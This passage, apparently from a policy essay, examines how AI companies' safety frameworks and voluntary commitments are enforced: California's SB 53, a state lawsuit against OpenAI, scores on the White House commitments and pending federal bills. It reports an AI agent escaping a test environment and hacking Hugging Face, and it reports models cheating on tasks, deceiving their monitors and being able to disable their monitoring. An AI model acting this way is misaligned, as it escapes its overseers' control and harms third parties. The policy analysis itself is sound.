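Many companies will be able to use that defence. Before the attorney general can penalise a developer for breaking its framework, a court has to interpret the framework, which the developer wrote. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a safety framework isn't a contract, and judges may or may not treat it the same way. If they don't, vague drafting will protect companies here much as it does in securities cases.

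California's largest case so far concerns OpenAI, which announced on 21 July 2026 that one of its AI agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. In its announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Department of Justice said the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

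California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

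In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) writes that Bonta calls OpenAI's assurances about safety and security deceptive. According to the complaint, OpenAI's models cheat on tasks, try to deceive the systems that monitor them and have carried out cyberattacks on third parties. Bonta also argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably endangers the community. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

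Nuisance and deception are much older grounds for suing than SB 53, and they can lead to much heavier consequences than a $1 million fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he calls risky.

The Hugging Face attack also doesn't clearly meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state within 15 days. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether an agent's escape from a testing environment qualifies. The state's lawsuit also cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company could disable their monitoring, which seems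 closer to what the legislators had in mind.

### Promises made to the White House

Before any of these laws, the US government relied on voluntary promises. In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on words from the original text. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own publications showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

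The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the first group's existing practices were probably closer to what the White House asked for, so the scores don't show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

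The results varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | 11 |

The first figure overstates how well the companies did, because half of them made no audio or image models and automatically got full marks. The other half averaged 84%. The paper also reports an average of 22.9% for protecting model weights, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored more than two thirds.

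A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had mostly not agreed to publish evidence and there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. But Wang and colleagues marked generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Some promises, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams, were too vague to assess with confidence.

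The White House set up no way to monitor companies' voluntary AI commitments, and a company that withdrew faced no penalty. Under their terms, companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so a signatory could now argue that SB 53 or the EU's AI Act had ended some of them, and it wouldn't have to announce this. When Anthropic removed its page about the commitments in 2025, readers had no official record to consult.

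The Trump administration has its own voluntary scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

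Auditors would fix part of what went wrong after 2023, because someone outside the company would check what it had done. But they would only report their findings and would have no say in whether the company may change its promises. The accord is voluntary, so a company could leave it without breaking the law. Leaving might still hurt the company, because the federal government is an important customer and has shown in its dispute with Anthropic that it will punish a supplier that displeases it.

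### Whether the law should fix promises in place

The best argument for turning a promise into a legal duty is that the duty survives when the company's interests change. BP's reporting duties survived such a change in 2026, and GSK's rule on sales pay lasted until its American agreements ended. A law can also bind every competitor at once, which answers the complaint that a careful company loses out to careless ones.

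But a law can also preserve a bad rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that acting too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may expose society to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to avoid both problems by letting companies design their own safeguards and requiring them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Williams and Freund also want frameworks to keep changing, because they doubt that the current ones will still be suitable as models improve. If California had written Anthropic's 2023 thresholds into law, the company would have been stuck with tests that it could no longer interpret confidently.

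The other objection is that companies will promise less once promises carry penalties. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking a strict framework but not for writing a loose one. Anthropic's compliance framework is thin, as one would expect from a company that understood this. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general statement about "systemic risk acceptance criteria", which closely resembled the language of the EU code. The regulator's vocabulary may have made it easier for xAI to drop a rule that outsiders could check.

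There is also some evidence against the objection. Among the revisions that companies gave some account of, Zhu found that 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them in the three published before SB 53 took effect, and 72% in the five published afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law helped, but companies were already loosening their frameworks before anyone could fine them for breaking one.

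The two objections apply mainly to laws that fix detailed promises or let companies decide everything they promise. Legislators could instead set a minimum that every developer must meet and regulate how companies change any promises beyond it. For example, the law could let a company strengthen its framework immediately but require 30 days' notice before weakening it. SB 53's 30-day period starts only after the change, which is too late for anyone to object. Notice would delay some sensible corrections, and a company could still go ahead despite every objection, but staff, customers and regulators would have a chance to respond while the old promise was in force.

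Congress is considering bills that would let the government intervene regardless of what a company had promised. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block models but would not set binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow, so a developer that had deleted its promise to pause might still have to slow down. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.
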